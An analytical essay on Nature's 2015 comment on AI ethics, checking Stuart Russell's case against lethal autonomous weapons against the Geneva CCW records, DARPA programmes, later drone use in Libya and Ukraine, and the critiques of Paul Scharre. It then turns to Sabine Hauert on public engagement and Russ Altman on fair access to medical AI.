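# "Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence", the Nature comment of May 2015

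## What the comment was and what led to it

The scientific journal *Nature* published "Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence" on 28 May 2015 (volume 521, pages 415 to 418) as a comment, its format for opinion by specialists. The comment consists of four short pieces, each with its own title and a single author. None of them reports new research, and the four authors issued no joint statement. The same issue carried *Nature*'s Insight supplement on machine intelligence, a set of review articles that included a survey of deep learning by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton.

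Stuart Russell, professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote that AI and robotics researchers must decide whether to support or oppose lethal autonomous weapons. Sabine Hauert, a lecturer in robotics at the University of Bristol, urged her colleagues to speak to the public instead of leaving the subject to alarming headlines. Russ Altman, professor of bioengineering, genetics, medicine and computer science at Stanford University, warned that medical AI could widen inequalities in health care and give doctors advice that the doctors cannot explain. Manuela Veloso, professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, described mobile robots that ask people for help with tasks they cannot do alone, and argued for a world where people and these robots live side by side.

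Russell's piece comes first in the comment and has the longest history behind it. He had appeared before a meeting of diplomats that spring, and much of his text reports on that meeting. *Nature* also made a podcast with him.

### The terms of the weapons debate

A lethal autonomous weapons system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages human targets without human intervention. Russell's example is an armed quadcopter that searches a city for enemy fighters and kills them. Remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles do not qualify, because people choose their targets.

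The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, defined autonomous weapons as those with autonomy in their "critical functions". The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), a statement to the Geneva meeting that Russell attended, lists these as selecting a target (searching for, detecting, identifying or tracking it) and attacking it. Some existing weapons already met that definition, though most of them ran autonomously only for short periods, against narrow classes of target and with an operator watching. The British delegation had far more capable systems in mind, and told the same meeting that these "do not exist and may never exist". Much of the disagreement in Geneva came from this difference in what people meant by "autonomous".

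International humanitarian law governs how wars are fought, whatever weapon a state uses, and three of its rules matter most here. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the military advantage, and precaution requires care to spare civilians in planning and carrying out the attack. The ICRC had "serious doubts" that autonomous weapons could follow these rules except in the simplest settings, but it was not asking for a ban or a moratorium.

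These discussions took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty in force since 1983. According to UN Geneva's *States Parties to Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons Conclude Discussions* (2015), the main text sets out how states join, and separate protocols, of which there were five by 2015, restrict particular weapons. Members had used a protocol to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had fielded them, and campaigners wanted a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons. But members decide by consensus, so a single state that keeps objecting can block a new protocol.

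Article 36, a British disarmament group, recommended "meaningful human control" as a focus for these talks when states first met on the subject in May 2014. In its paper *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* (2015), the group used the phrase to refer to control over each individual attack. The phrase caught on quickly, perhaps because nobody had settled what it meant. It could mean that a person approves every target, or that a person watches the machine and can call it off. One could even say that the engineers who programmed the weapon have some control.

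### From Puerto Rico to Geneva

Russell began 2015 at a conference in Puerto Rico, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosted from 2 to 5 January. FLI was a non-profit that the physicist Max Tegmark and others had founded the year before to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. The participant biographies in FLI's *The Future of AI* (2015) include Russell, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but not Hauert, Altman or Veloso. The programme covered autonomous weapons, with a talk by Heather Roff, a scholar of international ethics who belonged to a group campaigning against them.

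The Future of Life Institute (FLI) followed the conference with an open letter in January, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Its signatories recommended more research on making AI systems "robust and beneficial" and did not mention weapons. More than 8,000 people eventually signed. Russell is first on the list of prominent signatories, which also includes LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. The comment's other three contributors, Hauert, Altman and Veloso, are not on that list, but they may still have signed, since it has fewer than a hundred names.

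The letter came with a twelve-page paper on research priorities, which Russell and Tegmark helped to draft and which discussed weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* (2015) quotes the relevant passages. The drafters thought "it may be desirable to retain some form of meaningful human control" over vehicles and weapons, with a person either taking part in each decision or supervising, and that keeping such control would need technical work. Under law and ethics, they asked how to define meaningful human control over weapons and how to encourage transparency and public discussion. These are research questions, and none of the quoted passages proposes a ban. In his May comment, Russell went much further and told researchers that they had to take sides.

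Musk gave $10 million for research grants on 15 January, and by the 18th the letter had over 4,000 signatures. On 29 January the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society in the field, held a debate on autonomous weapons between Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch and the Georgia Tech roboticist Ron Arkin. So at least one scientific meeting had already held the kind of debate that Russell would ask for in *Nature*. Hauert had co-founded the robotics news site Robohub, whose *Should robots make life/death decisions?* (2015) invited readers to answer a survey on autonomous weapons three days before the diplomats met.

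The meeting in Geneva ran from 13 to 17 April. Russell calls it the "third major meeting" under the CCW, but the ICRC, the UN and the campaigners count it as the second meeting of experts, after the one in May 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) counts the April 2016 meeting as the third. Russell may have included the annual CCW conference of November 2014, at which states agreed to continue the talks. The mandate, which UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, reproduces, allowed for an informal discussion of up to five days and a report by the chair on his own responsibility, so the meeting could not adopt anything binding.

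Russell spoke first in the opening technical session, on the afternoon of 13 April. The liveliest account of his talk is by Mark Gubrud in The New Atlantis (2015). Gubrud was not a neutral observer, as he delivered a statement for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control the same day. By his account, Russell told the delegates that computers could recognise faces and a thousand categories of object as well as humans, could do so within milliseconds, and flew aircraft better than people. He showed a film of small quadcopters building a structure together. He said the humanoid killer robots seen in films would be slow and ineffective compared with what engineers could soon build. A small drone cannot carry much, he said, but a gram of shaped explosive would pierce a skull. He then objected that the whole discussion dwelt on the next few models of weapon. He said states should ask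 where the arms race would end and whether anyone wanted that outcome, given that physics, not AI, would set the limits on such weapons.

Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, recorded other parts of the session in *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015). According to her report, Russell called the definition of autonomy "straight-forward" and thought that inspectors could examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allowed meaningful human control. He added that a ban would not hold back useful applications of AI. He told the delegates that his field was in the process of taking a position because silence put its reputation at risk.

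The comment, published six weeks later, repeats much of this, including the question about the endpoint, physics as the limiting factor, the one-gram charge and the duty of professional societies to take a position. It does not repeat Russell's confidence about inspection. In *Nature* he concedes that the meaning of "meaningful" is still to be determined, which is a problem for the earlier claim because an inspector cannot check software against a standard that nobody has written. He was also now addressing AI researchers, and he told them to make up their minds, which he had assured the diplomats in Geneva they were doing.

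Paul Scharre, who had helped shape American policy on these weapons at the Pentagon, spoke in the same session. He shared the worry that rival systems might trigger one another, but he proposed that states agree on "rules of the road" for armed machines. Gubrud asked him whether such talks would not in effect legalise the machines.

### What the states said

Russell's few sentences on national positions are the part of the comment that one can check most closely. He correctly writes that several countries pressed for an immediate ban. Cuba, Ecuador and Pakistan did so on the first day, and by the end of the week Wareham could add the Holy See, Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine to the list.

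Russell quotes Germany as refusing to accept that a life-and-death decision be "taken solely by an autonomous system". Wareham quotes nearly the same sentence from the German delegation's statement of 17 April, with the further clause "without any possibility for a human intervention". That clause seems to leave room for a weapon that fires by itself while a person holds a veto. Russell may have been quoting the opening statement of 13 April instead. The Permanent Mission of Greece in Geneva's *Statement by Greece at the CCW Meeting of Experts* (2015) summarises that opening statement as saying that full autonomy is a line states should not cross. Either way, Germany ruled out acquiring LAWS for itself. It wanted a more formal CCW group of experts to work on transparency, and it did not call for a ban.

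Russell quotes Japan as saying it had no plan to build robots "with humans out of the loop". The records support the substance of the quotation. Wareham lists Japan with Canada, France and the United Kingdom as states that said they had no plans ever to acquire fully autonomous weapons, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2019) later wrote that Japan had repeatedly told CCW meetings it had no plan to develop them. None of the four states backed a prohibition.

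Russell is least exact about the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel, which he calls the leaders in developing the technology. He says all three suggested that a treaty was unnecessary because their internal weapons reviews already ensured compliance with international law. These reviews check whether a new weapon is legal before a state adopts it, and a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to conduct them.

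The British position fits his description well. The delegation explained its review process, saw no reason to think existing law would fail, and was "not convinced" of the value of new guidelines or legislation. A Foreign Office spokesperson, quoted in The Independent, saw no need for a prohibition. The government also said it had no intention of developing such weapons, which is hard to reconcile with Russell's description of it as a leader, unless he meant a leader in the component technologies.

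The American position was more guarded. Michael Meier, who delivered the U.S. Delegation's *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts* (2015), called it "premature" to say where the discussions should lead. He said that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which requires approval by senior officials and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", neither encouraged nor prohibited LAWS. On the last day the delegation proposed that states agree on a document about weapons reviews, as an interim step rather than a replacement for further talks. The proposal was a way of postponing a treaty, and a critic could fairly suspect it of being more, but it did not amount to saying that a treaty was unnecessary.

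Israel's delegation asked for "an open mind" about the possible benefits of autonomous weapons and suggested that using them carefully might even improve compliance with the law. It said human judgment would enter at every stage, from research through testing and review to the decision to use a weapon. Wareham does not name Israel among the five states that pointed to weapons reviews in the opening debate, but she lists it and the United States as the only two that openly kept the option of acquiring such weapons.

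Not everyone agreed that weapons reviews would be enough. India asked at what point gradual upgrades turn an existing weapon into a new one that needs a review. The group Article 36 objected that few states carry out reviews and that their standards differ. The ICRC said that national reviews were no substitute for considering international limits.

Russell's broadest claim is that almost all parties to the CCW agreed on the need for meaningful human control. The counts from Geneva are lower. Wareham found that 18 of the 32 states that spoke in the opening debate were interested in the concept. Goose, speaking for Human Rights Watch (2015) that afternoon, said nearly two-thirds had cited it, and Wareham also reaches two-thirds when she includes states that preferred "effective" or "adequate" control. France found the concept too vague, India's doubts had "deepened" since the previous year,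 Pakistan said it was confused, and the United States preferred to speak of human judgment.

There was wider agreement on a looser principle. The ICRC saw "broad agreement" that people should keep control over selecting and attacking targets, and Ireland's delegate observed on the last day that almost all speakers had rejected removing human control from life-and-death decisions. Russell seems to have taken this near-unanimity as support for the narrower phrase. Even the wider agreement was only among the states that spoke, and more than a third of the treaty's members had not come to Geneva. China's delegate had warned during the week against reading other states' silence as support.

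## Russell's case against autonomous weapons

### Feasible within years

Russell opened his piece in *Nature* by writing that the deployment of lethal autonomous weapons was feasible "within years, not decades", in practice if not in law. He wrote that engineers already had the vehicles, perception, motor control, navigation, mapping, tactical decision-making and long-term planning, and only had to combine them. As an example, he wrote that self-driving car technology and DQN, a program from DeepMind, could together support "urban search-and-destroy missions".

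DQN had learned to play 49 Atari video games from only the score and the pixels on the screen. On more than half of them it reached at least three-quarters of a professional human tester's score. Russell credited it with "human-like tactical control", which is fair for the fast shooting games at which it did best. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, over weeks' worth of play in which losing did no harm. DQN also scored about zero on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires planning ahead, so another system would have had to supply the long-term planning on Russell's list.

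Few people in arms control expected autonomous weapons so soon. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 2022, Russell recalled that Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel peace laureates had spoken of 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics had told him "18 months, tops". The estimates probably differed partly because people understood the word "autonomous" differently. Russell uses it in the sense that a chess program is autonomous. The programmers write the program but do not choose its moves, and it soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before. Similarly, an autonomous weapon picks its targets from what its camera records after launch, which the operator could not have known when sending it. Russell later told a UK parliamentary committee that Britain's definition was so demanding that the country's promise never to build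 autonomous weapons ruled out only "weapons that may never exist".

Russell cited two programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as evidence that armed forces had plans for such weapons. The first, Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA), is weak evidence. DARPA wanted small aircraft that could fly through buildings at up to 20 metres per second without a remote pilot. DARPA's *Zoom in, Zoom out* (2014) describes them as scouts for troops in cities and for rescue teams after disasters. Software would handle low-level tasks such as avoiding obstacles so that operators could concentrate on supervising. A later DARPA page adds the search for a downed pilot. None of these uses involves attacking anyone, although an armed drone would benefit from the same flying skills.

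The second programme, Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE), is closer to what Russell feared. He described teams of aircraft that would carry out "all steps of a strike mission" where jamming cut them off from a human commander. DARPA's January announcement, *Establishing the CODE for Unmanned Aircraft to Fly as Collaborative Teams* (2015), does not use that phrase. It describes aircraft that find and engage targets under "a single human mission supervisor", who would approve or reject the actions they recommend, or ask for more data. Russell left this supervisor out. But DARPA also wanted software that could cope with broken communications, and it did not explain how the supervisor would approve anything once the link had failed.

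The tests reported in DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) match Russell's description of CODE better than the one in DARPA's announcement. A human commander in Arizona gave objectives to up to six real and 24 virtual aircraft, which stood in for strike aircraft. When communications failed, the aircraft carried on "without live human direction" and searched for, located and engaged targets, some of which had appeared without warning. The tests took place against simulated air defences, not in combat, so they are only partial evidence.

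### The legal test

Russell is less reliable on the law. He writes that the 1949 Geneva Convention requires attacks to satisfy three criteria: military necessity, discrimination and proportionality. There are four Geneva Conventions of 1949, and they mainly protect people who can no longer fight or are in enemy hands, such as the wounded, prisoners and civilians under occupation. States wrote the rules on discrimination (which lawyers call distinction) and proportionality into the first Additional Protocol of 1977. Military necessity is much older, and the United States Army defined it in its code of 1863.

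The error matters a little for Russell's argument. Every state has joined the 1949 conventions, but the United States and Israel, two of the three countries he calls leaders in this technology, have not ratified the 1977 protocol. They accept distinction and proportionality as customary law, so those rules bind them anyway. But without the protocol, only national policy requires them to review their weapons, and they could change that policy.

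Russell also dates the Martens Clause to 1977 and describes it as a ban on weapons that violate the "principles of humanity" and the dictates of public conscience. The clause dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899 and is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate there. States repeated it in the protocols of 1977. It keeps people under the protection of those principles in cases that no treaty covers, but it does not mention weapons, and lawyers disagree about whether it could make a weapon illegal without some further rule. In 2022 Russell quoted the clause accurately, in the wording of the second 1977 protocol, which deals with civil wars, and called it a moral element in the law rather than a ban.

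These mistakes don't undermine his main legal point, that the three criteria require judgements he thought "difficult or impossible" for the AI systems of the time. Proportionality, for example, depends partly on the military advantage of an attack, which in turn depends on the rest of the campaign, and a drone's camera cannot show that. But an objection to current systems weakens as the systems improve. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had raised this point in a 2013 report, excerpted in Rešlová's teaching case *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Heyns thought that states should prohibit the machines if the machines could not comply with the law. He also reported the proponents' answer that one should compare the machines with the people who would otherwise decide, "which is not always a very high standard". If the machines did better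 than people, there might even be an obligation to use them.

A legal case for a ban must rest on principle if it is to hold regardless of what engineers achieve. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell describes one such position, which holds that the relevant legal rules derive from fundamental moral principles and that states may not reinterpret them to stay ahead in an arms race. Russell comes close to this position when he writes that letting machines choose whom to kill could violate human dignity, but he does not develop the idea.

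### Civilian lives and the threshold for war

Russell covers the case for these weapons in one sentence, saying they might reduce civilian casualties by attacking only combatants. Defenders of the weapons have made a fuller case. The roboticist Ron Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", software that would hold a military robot to the laws of war. According to an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a state that gave up autonomous weapons would lose speed and accuracy that could decide a future war.

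Russell lists several worries about autonomous weapons. States might go to war more readily if they could attack without immediate risk to their own people. Terrorists might use the weapons against civilians, and police forces might adopt them in peacetime. The first worry also applies to weapons that humans control. The political scientist Michael Horowitz notes that the growing use of drones had already raised questions about the threshold for using force, when more than ninety militaries and non-state groups had drones of some kind. Autonomy makes the problem worse only if it allows more attacks than human pilots could carry out.

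Russell took up that possibility in 2022 and used it to answer the claim about civilians better than he had in *Nature*. The claim depends on armies using autonomous weapons much as they use piloted drones. But armies might use the new weapons more often, in less clear-cut settings and against different targets, and other parties might acquire them. If a new weapon halves the number of civilians killed per attack but its owners attack four times as often, twice as many civilians die.

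### Where the technology leads

Russell wrote in 2015 that the "overriding concern" should be the probable endpoint of the technology rather than any of these. He had told the diplomats that once AI has improved enough, only physics will limit the weapons' range, speed and payload. Small aircraft cannot fly far, but they are agile and hard to hit, and they can still be lethal. He therefore expected "platforms deployed in the millions", against which people would be "utterly defenceless".

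Physics can show at most that such weapons are possible. Whether anyone would build millions of them depends on cost and military policy, and whether people would be defenceless depends on what the defenders do. The 2015 piece has no argument on either point. Russell made an argument about cost in Issues in Science and Technology. An army needs many people to launch many piloted drones at once, but autonomous weapons need no individual supervision, so the same small group could launch ten or a million. Russell called the result "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction". He added that a conflict fought with them could grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing an obvious line like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

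This changed what he thought campaigners should stress. The early campaign had warned of robots that mistake a child with a toy gun for a soldier. Russell now called the focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake", because it drew both sides into an argument about accuracy. Greater accuracy would answer the early campaign's objection, but it increases the danger at the endpoint, since whoever controls a large number of selective weapons could order them to kill the members of one ethnic group. The endpoint was already his main concern in 2015, so he mostly changed his emphasis. He also wanted to appeal to governments' self-interest, because he doubted that arguments from morality and honour would persuade them.

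The revised case also led Russell to consider a narrower treaty. At a meeting that Max Tegmark convened in late 2019, supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons discussed banning only small anti-personnel weapons, which would let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft. The precedent was the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states renounced exploding projectiles below 400 grams. Russell thought such a ban would be better than nothing, but he feared that it would concede the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pressing against the size limit.

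One remark in the 2022 essay suggests that Russell set accidents aside too quickly. He wrote that a self-driving car must not make mistakes, but that a weapon that works 80% of the time is good enough for an army, which could make up for failures by sending three. If each weapon succeeds with probability 0.8 and the failures are independent, all three fail with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so at least one succeeds in 99.2% of cases. But weapons that run the same software will often fail together in fog or under jamming. If such conditions make all three fail in 10% of missions, the remaining failures are independent, and each weapon still succeeds 80% of the time overall, the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 90%. If the weapons always fail together, it falls to 80%, the same as for a single weapon.

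The calculation also assumes that every failure is harmless, but some weapons will attack the wrong person. If one in twenty does (an invented figure), sending three instead of one triples the expected number of such attacks and raises the chance of at least one from 5% to about 14%, again assuming independence. Redundancy therefore makes the attacker more likely to succeed but puts bystanders at greater risk. At the same rate, a million weapons would make about 50,000 wrongful attacks, even if nobody intended a massacre.

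### Scharre's objections

Paul Scharre, who had spoken in the same session as Russell in Geneva, became the best-known critic of the endpoint argument after a short film, *Slaughterbots*, dramatised it in November 2017. He did not dispute that the technology existed. In an article announced in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), a page from the think tank where he worked, he objected to what the film assumed about governments and terrorists. Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes his list:

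- governments will mass-produce small lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction;
- no effective defence against them exists;
- governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists;
- terrorists are able to launch large coordinated attacks.

Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best" to "completely fanciful". The American government was already working on ways to shoot down, jam or catch small drones, he wrote, and chicken wire might stop the ones in the film. He also thought nobody could prevent terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons. This is a reason not to expect too much of a treaty, but it doesn't fully answer Russell, who was worried about weapons mass-produced in factories, which are easier to regulate than workshops.

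Russell replied together with Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn. According to Turchin's summary in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they argued that states may have an incentive to build large drone forces, that defence against drones is not easy, and that terrorists could obtain enough of them for a coordinated attack. Scharre answered in February 2018 in CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He observed that people who agree on what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, because much depends on politics and on how institutions react. He partly agreed about terrorism. After 13 homemade drones had attacked a Russian air base in Syria, he predicted larger attacks by non-state groups with more autonomous drones, though not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

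The remaining disagreement is mostly about states. Scharre doubts that governments want a tool for massacring civilians, and he is probably right about most of them. But they do want autonomous weapons for fighting other armies. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that he considers a total ban unrealistic for this reason. Trager sees the same obstacle in *Deliberating Autonomous Weapons*, a response to Russell's 2022 essay, and suggests that states try to stop the weapons from spreading instead of banning them. Neither argument removes Russell's worry, because an army that has bought such weapons in large numbers for the battlefield could also use them against a city.

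### The duty of professional societies

Russell ended his comment by insisting that the AI and robotics communities, represented by their professional societies, were "obliged to take a position", as physicists had done on nuclear weapons, chemists on chemical weapons and biologists on biological ones. He wanted debates at scientific meetings, studies by ethics committees, position papers and votes by members. He wrote that doing nothing amounted to a vote for continued development. He repeated this in 2022 in reply to colleagues who protested that they did not control how others used their inventions.

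Some of Russell's three precedents are more encouraging than others. Physicists spoke out about nuclear weapons after they had helped to build them, and the nuclear powers still have theirs. Biology supports his case better. In 1966, as he recounts in Issues in Science and Technology, American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons could become cheap weapons of mass extermination. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, and Britain helped to start the negotiations that led to a treaty. But biological weapons act slowly and are hard to control, so a country with nuclear weapons gave up little by renouncing them, whereas armies expect autonomous drones to be much more useful.

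AI researchers know better than diplomats how soon a machine could recognise a person, which made Russell's testimony useful. But they have no special expertise on whether governments would mass-produce the weapons or whether a treaty would hold. Russell partly allowed for this by asking the societies to hold debates and study the arguments before voting, although he had already told them which future was "not a desirable" one.

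### The weapons in use

In November 2017, Russia's ambassador told Russell at a CCW meeting that autonomous weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Less than four years later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) suggested that they might already have been used in combat. In 2020, forces of the Turkish-backed Tripoli government had pursued retreating troops with combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a Turkish quadcopter. According to the panel, these systems could attack without a data link to an operator.

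The "or" leaves open which weapon attacked whom. The panel did not establish that anybody had used the Kargu-2 in its autonomous mode, and, as Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out, it did not say for certain that such a system had killed anyone. Some press coverage said the retreating troops had suffered "significant casualties", but in the panel's text these were losses of air-defence systems. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer also disputed the story. Russell nevertheless wrote in 2022 that, according to the UN, troops had been "autonomously" hunted down, an adverb he added himself.

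It may be impossible to settle the matter. A Kargu-2 used autonomously looks exactly like one under manual control, as the analyst Zachary Kallenborn remarked in an article that Rešlová reproduces. This casts doubt on Russell's 2015 assurance to diplomats that inspectors could check a weapon for meaningful human control. An inspector might find that a weapon has an autonomous mode but be unable to tell whether a soldier switched it on during a particular attack. As late as August 2021, the ICRC described autonomous weapons as mostly confined to the same narrow uses as in 2015, and to places without civilians.

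The evidence from Ukraine is similar. The Ukrainian company Saker claimed in 2023 that its drone had carried out small-scale autonomous attacks. Scharre notes in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* that nobody had independently verified this, but he has no doubt that the technology for such a weapon exists. More often, a pilot chooses the target and software steers the drone over the last stretch if jamming breaks the link. Such a drone falls outside Russell's definition because a person has decided whom to attack. Russell was much closer to the truth about feasibility than the ambassador, although the public record contains no confirmed case of a machine choosing and killing a person without human involvement.

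His forecast about numbers has come true in a way he did not expect. By its government's count, Ukraine has produced millions of drones a year since 2024, and Choussat (2026) attributes 80% of the war's casualties to drones. Most of these drones have human pilots, so production on this scale did not require removing the operator, although pilots still limit how many drones can attack at once. According to Choussat, only a few drones get past the jamming, nets, guns and interceptors, which supports Scharre's point about countermeasures. But Choussat also lists human guidance as one of the weaknesses these defences exploit. A drone that needs no radio link keeps flying despite jamming, which gives armies a reason to remove the operator even if no government wants a weapon of mass destruction.

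## Hauert, Altman and Veloso on public debate, medicine and robots

### Hauert: speaking to the public

In "Shape the debate, don't shy from it", Sabine Hauert worried that some AI researchers were so irritated by hyped headlines that they had stopped talking to journalists or the public at all. This left taxpayers, policymakers and investors with a mostly one-sided story, in which robots take people's jobs and AI threatens human existence. She thought that researchers should tell the public, mainly through social media, what their machines can and cannot do. She also wanted the field to have leaders who could debate with Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

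Hauert lists four hurdles to communicating with the public. Many researchers have never blogged or made a video, they have little time, an online following takes years to build, and the committees that decide on grants and tenure rarely give credit for such work. Robohub, which she co-founded, tried to help with the first three. It ran short courses at robotics conferences, brought in journalists to help researchers write, filmed five-minute talks and shared the results with tens of thousands of followers. Researchers always had final approval of the text, which protects accuracy but also means no independent reporter asks awkward questions. Robohub had no power over those committees, so Hauert asks funders and universities to count views, shares and comments as well as citations.

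Hauert compared two works by the roboticist Rodney Brooks to show what citations miss. His 1986 paper on how to make robots react to their surroundings had collected nearly 10,000 citations in three decades, or about 28 a month. A video of Sawyer, a factory robot from his company Rethink Robotics, had received more than 60,000 views in a month. But a citation means that someone writing a paper found the earlier work relevant, while a view may last a few seconds. The comparison also uses a thirty-year average for the paper and a single month soon after the robot's launch for the video.

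Hauert only asked which of the two had more impact on public discourse, and it may well have been the video. But the video was a company's film about its own product, and the company closed in 2018. A committee that rewarded views would also have to reward *Slaughterbots*, which reached millions of people with the kind of story Hauert complained about.

As evidence that public engagement brings in money, she cited JIBO, a talking home robot developed by Cynthia Breazeal of MIT, which had raised over $2.2 million through crowdfunding. Fortune (2014) reported that the campaign attracted more than 3,500 backers and over $1.5 million in its first weeks, against a target of $100,000. But the company already had $5.59 million from investors, and most backers were ordering a robot rather than paying for research. According to *Goodnight, Sweet Bot*, the campaign eventually raised $3.7 million. The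 Robot Report puts the venture capital at $73 million, so crowdfunding supplied about 5% of the total.

JIBO reached its backers in September 2017, after many delays. Its list price was $899, nearly $700 more than Amazon's Echo speaker cost by then. JIBO's maker shut down in November 2018, and the following March the robots told their owners that the servers would soon be turned off. NTT Disruption, part of a Japanese telecoms group, bought some of the patents, but *Jibo is dead (again)* (2024) reports that NTT Disruption closed in 2023 and that JIBO ended with it. IEEE Spectrum reports that over a thousand people pledged $657,000 in 2015 for Buddy, another home robot, and that it also missed its delivery date. The public was enthusiastic about both robots before anyone knew whether they would be useful, and Hauert had wanted researchers to correct such inflated expectations.

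Hauert's largest proposal was that everyone with a stake in AI and robotics should pool a small part of their budgets, "say 0.1%", to pay for joint communication. She was concerned that lobby groups were already promoting the interests of large corporations. A flat percentage would not have helped much with that, because a company with a research budget of $10 billion would pay $10 million, as much as 20,000 university groups with $500,000 a year each. Nobody seems to have set up such a fund. The closest equivalent is probably the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that connects researchers with the public and now holds the copyright in Robohub. Robohub's listed supporters are scientific organisations such as AAAI, NeurIPS and RoboCup rather than companies.

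"Balance", as Hauert uses the word, may not give the public a balanced view of the risks. She presents the fear of an existential threat as a result of one-sided discussion and doesn't ask whether it might be justified. In a roundtable published by Robohub (2016), she complained that institutions were using robotics to raise money to prevent a "robopocalypse". Kambhampati (2015) went further in *Don't think of a Killer Robot*, a statement to a conference panel that July. He wanted the field to emphasise benefits "rather than dwell merely on the possible safety and security issues". He also thought that professional societies should help people debate all sides of a question, which will be difficult for a society that has already decided which side to emphasise.

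Surveys partly support Hauert. In the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 56% of the experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Most of the experts make their living from AI, so they are not neutral judges of it. Similar shares of both groups, 58% of the public and 56% of the experts, worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

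Many AI researchers take the existential threat seriously. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. If more researchers had spoken frankly in public, as Hauert wanted, they would have corrected some errors but would not necessarily have reassured anyone.

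### Altman: who benefits, and who can explain the advice

Russ Altman had high hopes for AI in medicine. In "Distribute AI benefits fairly", he described systems that find new disease categories in genetic data and health records, and doctors who call up a "virtual cohort" of similar patients to see how each treatment worked. He feared a two-tier system in which these tools help only people who can pay or belong to special groups. He thought governments and developers shared responsibility for preventing this.

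Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a national survey of American hospitals, about half of which answered. Predictive AI here means software that estimates, for example, a patient's risk of returning to hospital. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used it within their electronic records, but the rate varied a lot.

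| Type of hospital | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 81% | 86% |
| Independent | 31% | 37% |
| Large (400 beds or more) | 90% | 96% |
| Small (under 100 beds) | 53% | 59% |
| Urban | 77% | 81% |
| Rural | 48% | 56% |

Every group gained, but the gap between system and independent hospitals shrank only from 50 to 49 points, and the gap by size did not change. Rural hospitals caught up slightly. Because the survey doesn't classify patients, it cannot show that poorer people receive worse care as a result. Hospitals without a predictive model also avoid the harm a bad one could cause.

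Testing is therefore as important as access. Among hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024, 74% checked at least some of their models for bias, and 57% checked all or most of them, up from 44% a year earlier. The University of Minnesota's *Research Brief* on a study of the 2023 survey reports that only 44% of hospitals evaluated their models for bias, but this apparently excludes a further 29% that, according to Chang and colleagues, checked only a few models. The study also found that hospitals with more money and expertise were more likely to have models and to evaluate them. So patients at a poorly funded hospital are less likely to benefit from AI, and if the hospital does use it, staff are less likely to have tested it.

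Billing is among the fastest-growing uses of AI in hospitals. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of AI-using hospitals that applied it to billing rose from 36% to 61%. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that hospitals were less likely to evaluate billing models than clinical ones, although billing models can also make it harder for people to get care.

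Altman seems to have assumed that advanced systems would be scarce. In 2026 anyone with a phone can ask a free chatbot a medical question. The two tiers may turn out to be patients whose doctor checks the AI's advice and patients who have only the AI.

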